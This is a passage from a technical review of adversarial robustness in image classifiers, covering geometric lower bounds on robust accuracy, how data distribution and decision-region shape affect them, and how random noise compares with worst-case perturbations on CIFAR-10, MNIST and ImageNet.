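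The lower square lies entirely in one decision region and has an inradius of 10, so with the intrinsic dimension of 2 as the exponent, the formula gives a lower bound of (1 − 0.005)², or 99%. With the full dimension d, the lower bound is 100%, because the region below height 0.01 is unbounded and contains balls of any size. Both bounds are false because the data occupy a thin layer beside the boundary instead of filling the region. Low intrinsic dimension can therefore make the uniform bound false as well as loose.

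A robust classifier must be right at every point within ε of the sheets. These points form a tube that has all d dimensions, however few the sheets have, and training data cover it poorly. In the paper's experiment, every point on the two squares lies within 1 of at least one of the 450 training points, so a classifier that is right in a ball of radius 1 around each training point is right on both squares. But the paper's theorem implies that these balls fill at most about 3.5/d of the tube of radius 1 around the squares, which is 3.5% in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

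The experiments are consistent with this. Attacks with budgets below 1 still fooled networks trained on attacked examples with a budget of 1, and the budget needed fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the networks more robust. They were still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, using the original 450 points.

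High codimension does not necessarily make a classifier fragile. A shift along an unused coordinate adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it cannot change which point is nearest. Such shifts therefore don't affect a nearest-neighbour classifier, although they did affect the trained networks.

The paper also measured the direction of successful attacks on two classes that lie on circles of radius 1 and 3. When only one direction led off each circle, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of it, compared with about 11% of randomly chosen directions. With 500 such directions the figure was 93%, but this is weak evidence about the attack because more than 99.9% of random directions would also pass the test. In a space with many unused coordinates, a perturbation points almost entirely off the circle unless something constrains it to follow the circle.

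### Changing the data without changing the task

The strongest evidence that the spread of the data matters comes from experiments that change the spread while keeping the task the same. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* reports such experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, whereas CIFAR-10 values spread across the whole range. The researchers moved each collection towards the other. They smoothed the digits by averaging neighbouring pixels and keeping the larger of the averaged and original values, which gives the strokes soft grey edges. They also made a binarised version by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes each pixel value away from 0.5 according to a level p:

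new value = ½ + ½ sign(2x − 1) |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, and lower levels pull them towards 0.5. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16, and an infinite level binarises the image.

For every version, the researchers trained one new network normally and another on attacked examples, which is called adversarial training. They tested each network on the same version it was trained on, so the results don't measure how well a network performs on unfamiliar images. The attack was a gradient search with an L∞ budget of 0.3 for the digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

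| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
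| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Under ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by about two points between the original CIFAR-10 images and level 16, while accuracy under attack rose by 36. Smoothing the digits lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points and clean accuracy hardly at all. The fully binarised CIFAR-10 images are a less reliable comparison, because the drop to 80.3% suggests that binarising removed information the classifier needed.

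If the geometric bound assumes uniform data in the pixel cube, it does not reflect the differences between the MNIST versions. They all have 784 coordinates and the same budget, so the inradius formula guarantees at most 0.4^784, about 10⁻³¹², for each.

Binarised digits are an example of data that make robustness easy. A classifier can first round every pixel to 0 or 1, which undoes any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 equals its clean accuracy. The data have a gap around 0.5 in every coordinate, and the decision boundary can run through it, much as in the one-dimensional example where the density falls to zero at the boundary. A density cap does not cover this case, because binarised images lie exactly on the corners of the cube and no finite M bounds their density.

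Certificates confirm that this robustness is not just a failure of the attack. An existing method for training certifiable networks reached a certified accuracy of 97.0% on binarised digits (with a clean accuracy of 97.65%), but only 62.3% on the original digits.

Rounding doesn't explain the intermediate versions, and the researchers tested two other explanations. Saturated images lie near the corners of the pixel cube, so an adversary who must stay inside the cube has less room. The volume of allowed perturbations around a binarised CIFAR-10 image is smaller by a factor of roughly 2²⁹⁸⁸. But letting the attack leave the cube lowered accuracy only from 79.7% to 79.4% on the binarised images, and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals.

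Saturation also moves images of different classes farther apart. To test whether distance was the cause, the researchers reduced the contrast of the original and binarised digits until the distances between their classes matched those of digits smoothed over 5 pixels. Accuracy under attack was 94.9% for the original digits and 98.5% for the binarised ones, compared with 89.6% for the smoothed digits. A geometric bound therefore cannot use average distances between classes in place of boundary distances.

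A similar pattern appeared with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.7%, and adversarial training gave 65.3% under attack. Reducing the images to their outlines lowered clean accuracy to 88.3% but raised accuracy under attack to 86.6%. Brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images also changed accuracy under attack substantially, with little effect on the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models, so a camera's exposure setting could affect a robustness score.

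These figures describe trained networks, not the best robust accuracy that each version of the data allows. On the original CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 90.3% of its training images under attack but only 43.2% of the test images. Test accuracy under attack rose with the number of training images and was still rising at the full training set. Some of the difference between the CIFAR-10 versions may therefore come from how many examples a network needs to learn a robust boundary, rather than from how much of the data must lie near one.

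## What does the assumption of equal decision regions do to the bound?

The geometric bound requires a value that every decision region's inradius meets or exceeds. The number of classes and the total volume of their regions aren't enough to determine this value, so an easy substitute is to assume that all the regions have the same size. If the sizes differ, the bound can be too low or too high, depending on how much of the data each region holds.

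In the examples below, the classifier labels every input correctly and the data are uniform inside each region, which isolates the effect of the regions' size and shape.

### Equal sizes as the worst case

Suppose K regions have the same shape and a fixed total volume V, and the data are uniformly distributed over their union. Scaling a shape by a factor s multiplies its volume by s^d and its surface area by s^(d−1). A region of volume v therefore has surface area c × v^((d−1)/d), where c depends only on the shape.

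The exponent is below 1, so this function is concave, which means that each extra unit of volume adds less surface than the one before. Moving a little volume from a larger region to a smaller one adds more surface to the smaller region than it takes from the larger. The total keeps rising until all the regions are equal:

total surface area ≤ K × c × (V/K)^((d−1)/d)

The surface bound limits boundary mass to ε times surface area divided by volume, so the bound is most pessimistic when the regions are equal. A limit calculated for equal regions therefore also holds for any other division of the same volume.

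Surface area gives only an upper limit on boundary mass, but for balls and cubes the conclusion is exact. The safe volume of such a region is v(1 − ε/r)^d, where the inradius r is proportional to v^(1/d). Differentiating with respect to v shows that an extra unit of volume adds (1 − ε/r)^(d−1) units of safe volume, which is larger for large regions than for small ones. Equal sizes therefore give the smallest total safe volume at any budget.

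### Equal sizes as the best case

If two equal square regions have a total area of 1 and a decision boundary along every side, each square has sides of 0.707. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, removing a strip of width 0.05 along each edge leaves 0.737 of the total area. If the areas are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the inner squares have areas of 0.720 and 0.047, or 0.767 together. The unequal squares therefore leave more area safe from perturbation, as the concavity argument requires.

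In that comparison, the large square holds 90% of the data. The large square keeps 80% of its inputs and the small one keeps 47%, so if each class holds half the data, robust accuracy is only 0.634.

| Areas of the two squares | Robust accuracy if data follow area | Robust accuracy if each class holds half the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.767 | 0.634 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.801 | 0.405 |

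The guarantee of 0.737, calculated for equal squares, is conservative throughout the middle column but false for both unequal pairs in the last column. In the bottom row, the small square has an inradius of exactly 0.05, so the adversary can reach the boundary from every point in it, and the classifier gets half the data wrong.

The reversal holds for balls and cubes in general. When every class holds the same share of the data, robust accuracy is the plain average of the regions' safe shares, (1 − ε/r)^d, where r is a region's inradius. This share is a concave function of volume as long as ε is less than (d + 1)/(2d) times the inradius. That factor is always above one half, so if ε is at most half the smallest inradius, equal sizes give the highest possible average, and assuming them overstates robust accuracy whenever the sizes differ.

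Standard benchmarks resemble the last column. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each of its ten classes, so about a tenth of them fall in each decision region of an accurate classifier, regardless of the region's volume.

A separate inradius rᵢ and data share pᵢ for each region repair the bound:

robust accuracy at ε ≥ a − Σ pᵢ [1 − (1 − ε/rᵢ)^d]

This is exact for the squares. If the data shares are unknown, using the smallest inradius for every region still gives a valid lower bound. With areas of 0.9 and 0.1, that bound is 0.47, which is the true accuracy if all the data lie in the small square.

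A single budget ε also affects regions of different sizes unequally. In the second row of the table, ε is 11% of the large square's inradius and 32% of the small one's. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, object to using one ε for every input, because a budget large enough to be interesting for isolated points may let the adversary turn one real data point into another of a different class. They also confine the adversary to points closer to the original input than to any other data point. This avoids the problem, but it changes the definition of robust accuracy and applies only to a fixed set of data points.

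### Shape can matter more than size

In a high-dimensional space, you can infer very little about a region's inradius from its volume. A square with one-ninth the area of another has one-third its inradius, but a 3,072-dimensional cube with one-ninth the volume of another has an inradius only 0.07% smaller. Halving the cube's inradius would require dividing its volume by about 10⁹²⁵. Ordinary differences in volume therefore hardly affect the inradius of regions with the same shape, but differences in shape can affect it greatly.

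Suppose a classifier assigns each CIFAR-10 image a class by the first decimal digit of one chosen pixel value. Nine parallel cuts divide the pixel cube into ten equal slabs, each 0.1 wide. Suppose also that the images are uniform over the cube and the L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

Each cut leaves a vulnerable strip 0.031 wide on either side, so the true safe share is 1 − 18 × 8/255, or 0.435. Each slab has an inradius of 0.05, so the inradius formula gives (1 − 0.627)^3072, about 10⁻¹³¹⁷. The regions are convex and exactly equal, and the data are uniform, so every assumption holds. The bound is valid, but it accounts for almost none of the robust accuracy.

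Any of these slabs that lies between two cuts has a safe share of 37%. A cube of the same volume, 0.1, centred inside the pixel cube, has a safe share below 10⁻⁸⁶, because it has 6,144 faces that are decision boundaries and the slab has only two. The formula instead gives the cube a safe share about 10¹²³⁰ times as large as the slab's, because the cube's sides are 0.99925 long and its inradius is therefore ten times the slab's.

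Slabs also show how much the concavity argument depends on the regions having the same shape. Nine cuts have the same total area wherever they fall, so the safe share for uniform data is still 0.435 if nine of the slabs are 0.07 wide and the last, at one end, is 0.37 wide. Equal sizes are then neither the worst case nor the best. But if each class holds a tenth of the data, more of the data lies in the narrow slabs, and robust accuracy drops to 0.23.

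### The shape of trained networks' regions

Real decision regions violate the convexity assumption. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) took four images that a classifier assigned to the same class and blended them in varying proportions to form a four-cornered sheet of images. A convex region containing the corners would contain the whole sheet. They did this once for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes in six classifiers. Depending on the classifier, between 58.5% and 93.5% of the sheets contained sampled points with another label. Each of those sheets is a counterexample to convexity, although Swaminathan and Akgün don't present the result as a measure of it.

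They then bent the failed sheets, moving points with the wrong label back into the region, until the sampled points passed. This worked for all 6,000 sheets. The result is consistent with simply connected regions, in which any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the region, but it doesn't rule out the pinholes that make the surface bound false. In three or more dimensions, a loop can slip around a ball-shaped pocket of another class, so a region full of these pockets can still be simply connected.

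Measurements of curvature also indicate that the regions are not convex. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the nearest boundary points around CIFAR-10 test images and calculated how the boundary bends there. At every point they measured, the boundary bent inward in some directions and outward in others, whereas the boundary of a convex region never bends inward towards a point inside it.

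The boundary of a decision region is close on many sides, more as it is in a high-dimensional cube than in a slab. From a point in a slab, only one direction and its opposite lead straight to the boundary, and the perpendicular directions never reach it. For each of 100 images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 perturbation directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. In an ordinarily trained network, 89 of the images had a boundary within an L2 distance of 0.25 even in the tenth direction.

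The regions also don't border one another evenly. Paiton and colleagues recorded which classes lay across the boundary in those 50 directions and measured their variety by entropy. An even spread over the nine other classes would give an entropy of at least 2.2, but in the ordinarily trained network it was 1.01 for cars and 1.79 for trucks. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for birds and ships.

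Before training, decision regions can contain very unequal shares of the data. Swaminathan and Akgün found that one untrained network assigned all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images to one of the 100 classes. Training on balanced data evens out the number of images in each region, but not necessarily the regions' volumes.

### How much of the pixel cube does a class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. This set lies inside the decision region and includes images that no person would recognise. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%.

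They measured dimension by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio equals k when the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the confident region of each class had a ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. (The earlier estimate of 20 comes from a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples.) On ImageNet, the confident regions of an ordinary network spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

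Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every input, which makes adversarial examples unavoidable. They support this with a model in which the region is a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The ellipsoid's centre and the input are independent random points, both uniform in the pixel cube. If R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes, the expected squared distance from the input to the ellipsoid is

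(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Each coordinate of the difference between two uniform points has a variance of 1/6. The first term sums this variance over the D − d coordinates in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In the remaining d coordinates, the input lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term is the square of its distance outside the ellipsoid.

They report that, with half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has all 3,072. The formula gives only 11 in the second case because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, ignoring its short axes. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. The model therefore shows the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why such small perturbations succeed.

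The formula also assumes uniform inputs, and real images are far from uniform. Salvatore and colleagues checked this by starting their search from photographs instead of noise, with the truck class as the target. Across networks, the distances from photographs rose and fell with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports the comparison between networks, but it doesn't show that the ellipsoid formula describes any one network accurately.

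A high participation ratio doesn't show that a region is large. The ratio ignores scale, so a tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions scores 3,072. It also ignores most differences in shape that matter to the bound. For example, uniform samples from one of the ten slabs would score about 3,071, although the slab has a far larger safe share than a cube with the same score. A million samples of pure noise would score about 3,063, so we should expect a score near 3,060 if the search moves the starting noise only slightly. The score does show that confident inputs for every class are scattered throughout the pixel cube.

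The main test of the argument used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had confident regions of lower dimension, and random noise lay farther from those regions. The average participation ratio was still about 250 in the most robust networks. No network was trained to lower the dimension of its confident regions, so the experiment shows only a correlation, and adversarial training may change accuracy under attack and dimension independently.

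The confidence threshold complicates the comparison between ordinary and robust networks. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident on the images they classify correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore selects a much more extreme part of a robust network's decision regions than of an ordinary network's.

Participation ratios can differ widely between classes in the same network. One adversarially trained network with 43.21% accuracy under attack had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. In a network with 71.07% accuracy under attack, the ratio was 80 for deer and 140 for horses. These differences make it hard to defend treating the regions of a robust network as copies of one shape, although participation ratios do not measure volume.

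### Measuring the boundary instead of the regions

The slab example suggests measuring the amount of boundary directly, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* does so with a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The formula gives the volume within ε of a smooth surface as a polynomial in ε. The first term is 2ε times the surface area, and the later terms depend on curvature. For uniform data and a small enough ε, boundary mass is therefore proportional to the area of the boundary, whatever the sizes of the regions on either side.

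For each estimate, the paper draws 100,000 random points and runs a quick gradient attack from each to see whether it finds a boundary within ε. Its main results cover small boxes around training images and around boundary points between training images of different classes. They leave out the figures for the whole pixel cube, which were too noisy to be informative.

The experiments varied dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the boundary volume near training data was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. Networks with the same classes, data and design can have different amounts of boundary near the data, and a formula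 based only on the number and size of the regions would not reflect this.

These estimates don't directly give robust accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes. They used ε from 0.0003 to 0.003, at least ten times smaller than 8/255. On MNIST, boundary volume near the training data already grew faster than in proportion to ε, which the paper attributes to curvature. The attack can also miss a nearby boundary, which makes the estimated boundary mass too small.

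Other work measures the boundary in feature space, where the numbers passed to the network's last layer represent each input. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025), a paper on the decision boundaries of language models, notes that a linear last layer divides this space into convex polytopes. The decision regions are therefore convex in feature space even when they are not convex in pixel space. But with ten classes and hundreds of features, some directions leave every comparison between class scores unchanged, so every region extends to infinity and equal volume has no clear meaning.

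Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, avoid the problem by weighting the boundary by the density of the data. For a two-class problem, they prove that

boundary mass at ε ≈ 2ε × (data density added up over the boundary)

with an error proportional to ε². They then divide by the share of the data in the smaller class. A thin strip of vulnerable inputs counts for more when it makes up a large part of one class, as it does in the small square.

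They also predict the effect of a transformation that stretches the feature space. Stretching along the boundary increases its area but lowers the data density by the same factor, so boundary mass is unchanged to first order. Doubling distances across the boundary halves the boundary mass. For the same reason, the slabs' extent in the other 3,071 directions has no effect on their robustness. In 74 tests with known distributions and transformations, the median error of the prediction was 0.38%.

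Boundary mass can also change while accuracy stays almost the same. Zhang and colleagues trained the last layer with a penalty on data close to the boundary, which lowered their measure by 16–36% and changed accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. They wanted to predict how many labelled examples a task needs, and they measured distances in feature space. To get a bound for pixel perturbations from this result, we would need a limit on how far a small change in pixels can move the features.

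### Looseness depends on the trained network

Salvatore and colleagues examined several networks, including a WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier, trained without attacks. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, so its robust accuracy on those images is also zero. The inradius formula correctly guarantees no accuracy for this network at this budget.

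The formula also guarantees nothing for the network with 71.07% accuracy under attack, so the bound there may be as much as 71 points too low. Both networks classify the same images into the same ten classes in the same pixel cube, so assumptions about the number and size of regions cannot explain the difference.

Paiton and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. They chose 100 test images that both networks classified correctly and searched for the decision boundary nearest to each.

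| L2 budget | Images with no boundary found within the budget, ordinary training | Images with no boundary found within the budget, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

The search can overestimate distances, so these counts are upper estimates. Across the tested networks, the training method affected boundary distance much more than architecture or test accuracy did. At a budget of 0.5, the inradius formula's guarantee of zero matches the result for the ordinarily trained network, but up to 72 of the 100 images may be safe after adversarial training.

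## How much less damage does random noise do than the worst perturbation?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, shifted every pixel value of CIFAR-10 test images by a random amount of up to 0.03. An ordinarily trained network kept its correct predictions for 97.6% of these perturbations, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 0%. Any sound lower bound on the network's robust accuracy must therefore be zero, even though random noise of this size rarely causes an error.

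### Noise against a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an input is flat and lies at an L2 distance of m. An adversary can cross it with a perturbation of length m that points straight at it. Gaussian noise instead adds an independent bell-curve random number, with standard deviation σ, to each of the d coordinates. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary helps to cross it, and this part is also a bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however large d is. So:

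share of noisy copies that change class = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The length of the noise does depend on the dimension. The squares of its d coordinates add up to about dσ², so the noise is about σ√d long. For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, σ = 0.1 and a boundary distance of m = 0.5, the noise is about 5.5 long, or 11 times the boundary distance, but it changes the class of only about 3 noisy copies in 10 million.

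| σ | Typical length of the noise | Share of noisy copies that change class when m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | less than 10⁻²³ |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.00003% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 16% |

Real boundaries are close in many directions. Paiton and colleagues searched perpendicular directions and found that the boundary distance grew smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few. But each extra flat wall at distance m adds at most Φ(−m/σ) to the share of noisy copies that change class. A 3,072-dimensional cube with an inradius of 0.5 has 6,144 walls, yet noise with σ = 0.1 moves only 0.18% of noisy copies of its centre outside. The same noise would move practically all of them outside a ball of radius 0.5, because the ball's surface is that close to the centre in every direction.

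### The √d rule and the curvature condition

Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its boundary distance by a factor proportional to √d. They measured this robustness as the radius of the largest sphere around an input on which at most a chosen share of points change class. For a share of 1%, the formula above gives a radius of about √d/2.33 times the boundary distance m, or about 24m for CIFAR-10.

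*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to curved boundaries and to perturbations that are only partly random. It picks k directions at random and lets an adversary choose the worst combination of them. With a flat boundary in d dimensions, the adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times as long as the worst-case perturbation, because k random directions capture only about √(k/d) of the worst-case perturbation's length. An adversary limited to 31 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space needs a perturbation only about 10 times as long as the worst-case one. With a single random direction the factor is of order √d, but it varies widely, since the direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

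For a curved boundary between two classes, the theorem requires the boundary to be flat enough. Flatness at each boundary point is measured by the largest ball on either side that touches the point without crossing the boundary, keeping the smaller of the two. The smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary must be at least 5d/k times the input's distance to the boundary, where d is the number of dimensions and k is the number of directions, and larger still when k is small. For 31 directions in 3,072 dimensions, 5d/k is about 500.

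The requirement is strict because a partly random perturbation moves mostly parallel to the boundary, covering a distance of about m√(d/k). Over that distance, a boundary of radius R bends away from a flat one by about m²d/(2kR). At R = 5md/k, the bend is a tenth of the distance to the boundary. The theorem applies the condition separately to each pair of nearby classes, so it allows sharp corners where three regions meet.

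Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/k) rule on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They restricted the search to a random subspace with a hundredth of the input's dimensions, for which the rule predicts a factor of 10, and measured average factors between 10.4 and 11.0. They checked curvature directly only in two-dimensional slices, because it is hard to estimate over a whole boundary. The agreement is therefore better evidence for the rule than for the curvature condition.

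### When random tests miss a nearby boundary

Random noise can also hide a weakness from the people who test a classifier. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered noise spread uniformly over a ball of radius δ around an input. For a flat boundary at distance m, with m no greater than δ, they proved:

share of noisy copies that change class ≤ ½(1 − m²/δ²)^(d/2)

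If the noise is twice as long as the distance m to the boundary, the share of noise vectors that cross the boundary is below 10⁻¹⁹² in 3,072 dimensions. This share shrinks exponentially with the dimension d because the total length of the noise is fixed, so each coordinate gets less of it. If the standard deviation per coordinate, σ, is fixed instead, the noise gets longer as d grows and the share stays at Φ(−m/σ).

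The simplest model has two classes, each spread over a ball of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Suppose the data are uniform in 10,000 dimensions and the centres are 0.1 apart. The balls overlap almost completely, yet the theorems guarantee an accuracy above 99.999%, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the prediction for more than 99.999% of inputs, while random noise of length up to 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time.

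The contrast disappears in another of their models, where the two classes are half-balls that touch along their flat faces. The typical distance to the boundary and the part of the noise that points toward it both shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the ratio m/σ stays about the same. Noise of length up to 0.5 changes the class of about 15% of inputs, however high the dimension. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests miss the vulnerability because of a margin between the data and the boundary.

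The image experiments used an attack that follows a single gradient direction. Each image on which the attack succeeded was also tested with 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple of the attack's length. For CIFAR-10, a separate network was trained for each pair of classes. Across a set of these pairs, the attack succeeded on a median of 90% of correctly classified test images. At five times the attack's length, at least one random perturbation changed the class of only 2.6% of the images vulnerable to the attack, and at ten times, 41%. For an ImageNet network, the share at ten times was 2.5%.

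These results support the contrast between noise and attacks, but they don't fit the flat-boundary formula closely. If each boundary were flat and lay where the attack found it, noise ten times as long as the attack would have changed the class of about 0.003% of the CIFAR-10 images at least once. The same calculation gives 99% for Fashion-MNIST, which has only 784 dimensions, but the observed figure was 57%. A one-step attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary, which would help explain the CIFAR-10 result. But correcting for this would widen the Fashion-MNIST discrepancy, so some of those boundaries probably curve away from the images.

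### What errors in noise reveal

The flat-boundary formula can also be inverted to give the distance to the boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies changes class, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to argue that nearby adversarial examples are unsurprising. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23, while the noise itself typically has a length of about 5.5 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

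They compared this prediction with trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that produced errors 1% of the time, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the flat-boundary line, both for networks trained normally and for those trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. The attack can overestimate distances, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

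The prediction can be poor for a single image. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

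A classifier can make errors in noise without having an error close to the clean image. If it were correct everywhere within 5.7 of the image and wrong everywhere else, noise with σ = 0.1 would also cause errors about 1% of the time, but the nearest error would be 5.7 away instead of 0.23. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to prove that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where μ is the error rate in noise. For clean images, the evidence linking errors in noise to nearby errors is experimental, and one adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but made no fewer errors in noise.

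Testing with noise can still reveal a false claim of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, such as compressing the image before classifying it. These defences had seemed to work only because they left attacks without a useful gradient, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

The findings of Ford and Sutton are compatible because they concern different noise levels. At σ = 0.1 and m = 0.5, a tester would need millions of noisy copies to see one error. At σ = 0.215, 1% of copies would be misclassified, so a few hundred would be enough to reveal the boundary. The distance estimated from those errors would be right only if the boundary stayed flat out to the length of the noise, which is about 12 at this σ.

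Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The way each group measured robustness may explain part of this difference. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of length 5 or less succeeded, so doubling an image's distance to the decision boundary from 0.5 to 1 would not change their figure.

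### Tolerating a small share of bad perturbations

If noise is the real threat, a guarantee against every perturbation is stricter than the user needs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness. The user chooses a distribution of perturbations and a tolerance ρ, and the classifier passes on an input if it gives the wrong label for at most a share ρ of the perturbations.

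With a flat boundary, Gaussian noise and a tolerance of 1%, an input passes if it lies at least 2.33σ from the boundary. At σ = 0.1 that distance is 0.23, whereas withstanding every perturbation as long as the noise would require a distance of 5.5. Robey and colleagues prove that, in the high-dimensional settings they study, meeting the 1% requirement does not lower clean accuracy below that of the best possible classifier. They also show that it needs no more training data than ordinary learning, while learning to resist every perturbation can need arbitrarily more. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat the alternatives by six percentage points in a test with a 1% tolerance.

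*PRBench* disputes that result. Zhang and colleagues say the earlier code appeared to include misclassified images in its score, and they count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, expressed as a share of all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correctly classified images that pass at 1% tolerance | All images that are correct and pass | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
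|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually produces more probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. The third column supports this conclusion, but the order is reversed in the fourth because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. For a user who faces only weak noise, simple training on noise works best here. When the noise reaches 0.1 per pixel value, the adversarially trained network does better even over all images, classifying about 81% of noisy copies correctly, compared with 78%.

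Probabilistic robustness has lower bounds of its own. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive one from the overlap between two distributions, one of small perturbations and one of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their formula simplifies to

share of noisy copies classified correctly ≥ 1 − (average loss on noisy copies) / (smallest loss on any misclassified input)

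The loss here is cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, which is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 whenever the classifier is wrong. An average loss of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the classifier labels at least 93% of noisy copies correctly. The bound can be very loose, because a few confident mistakes raise the average loss far more than they raise the error rate.

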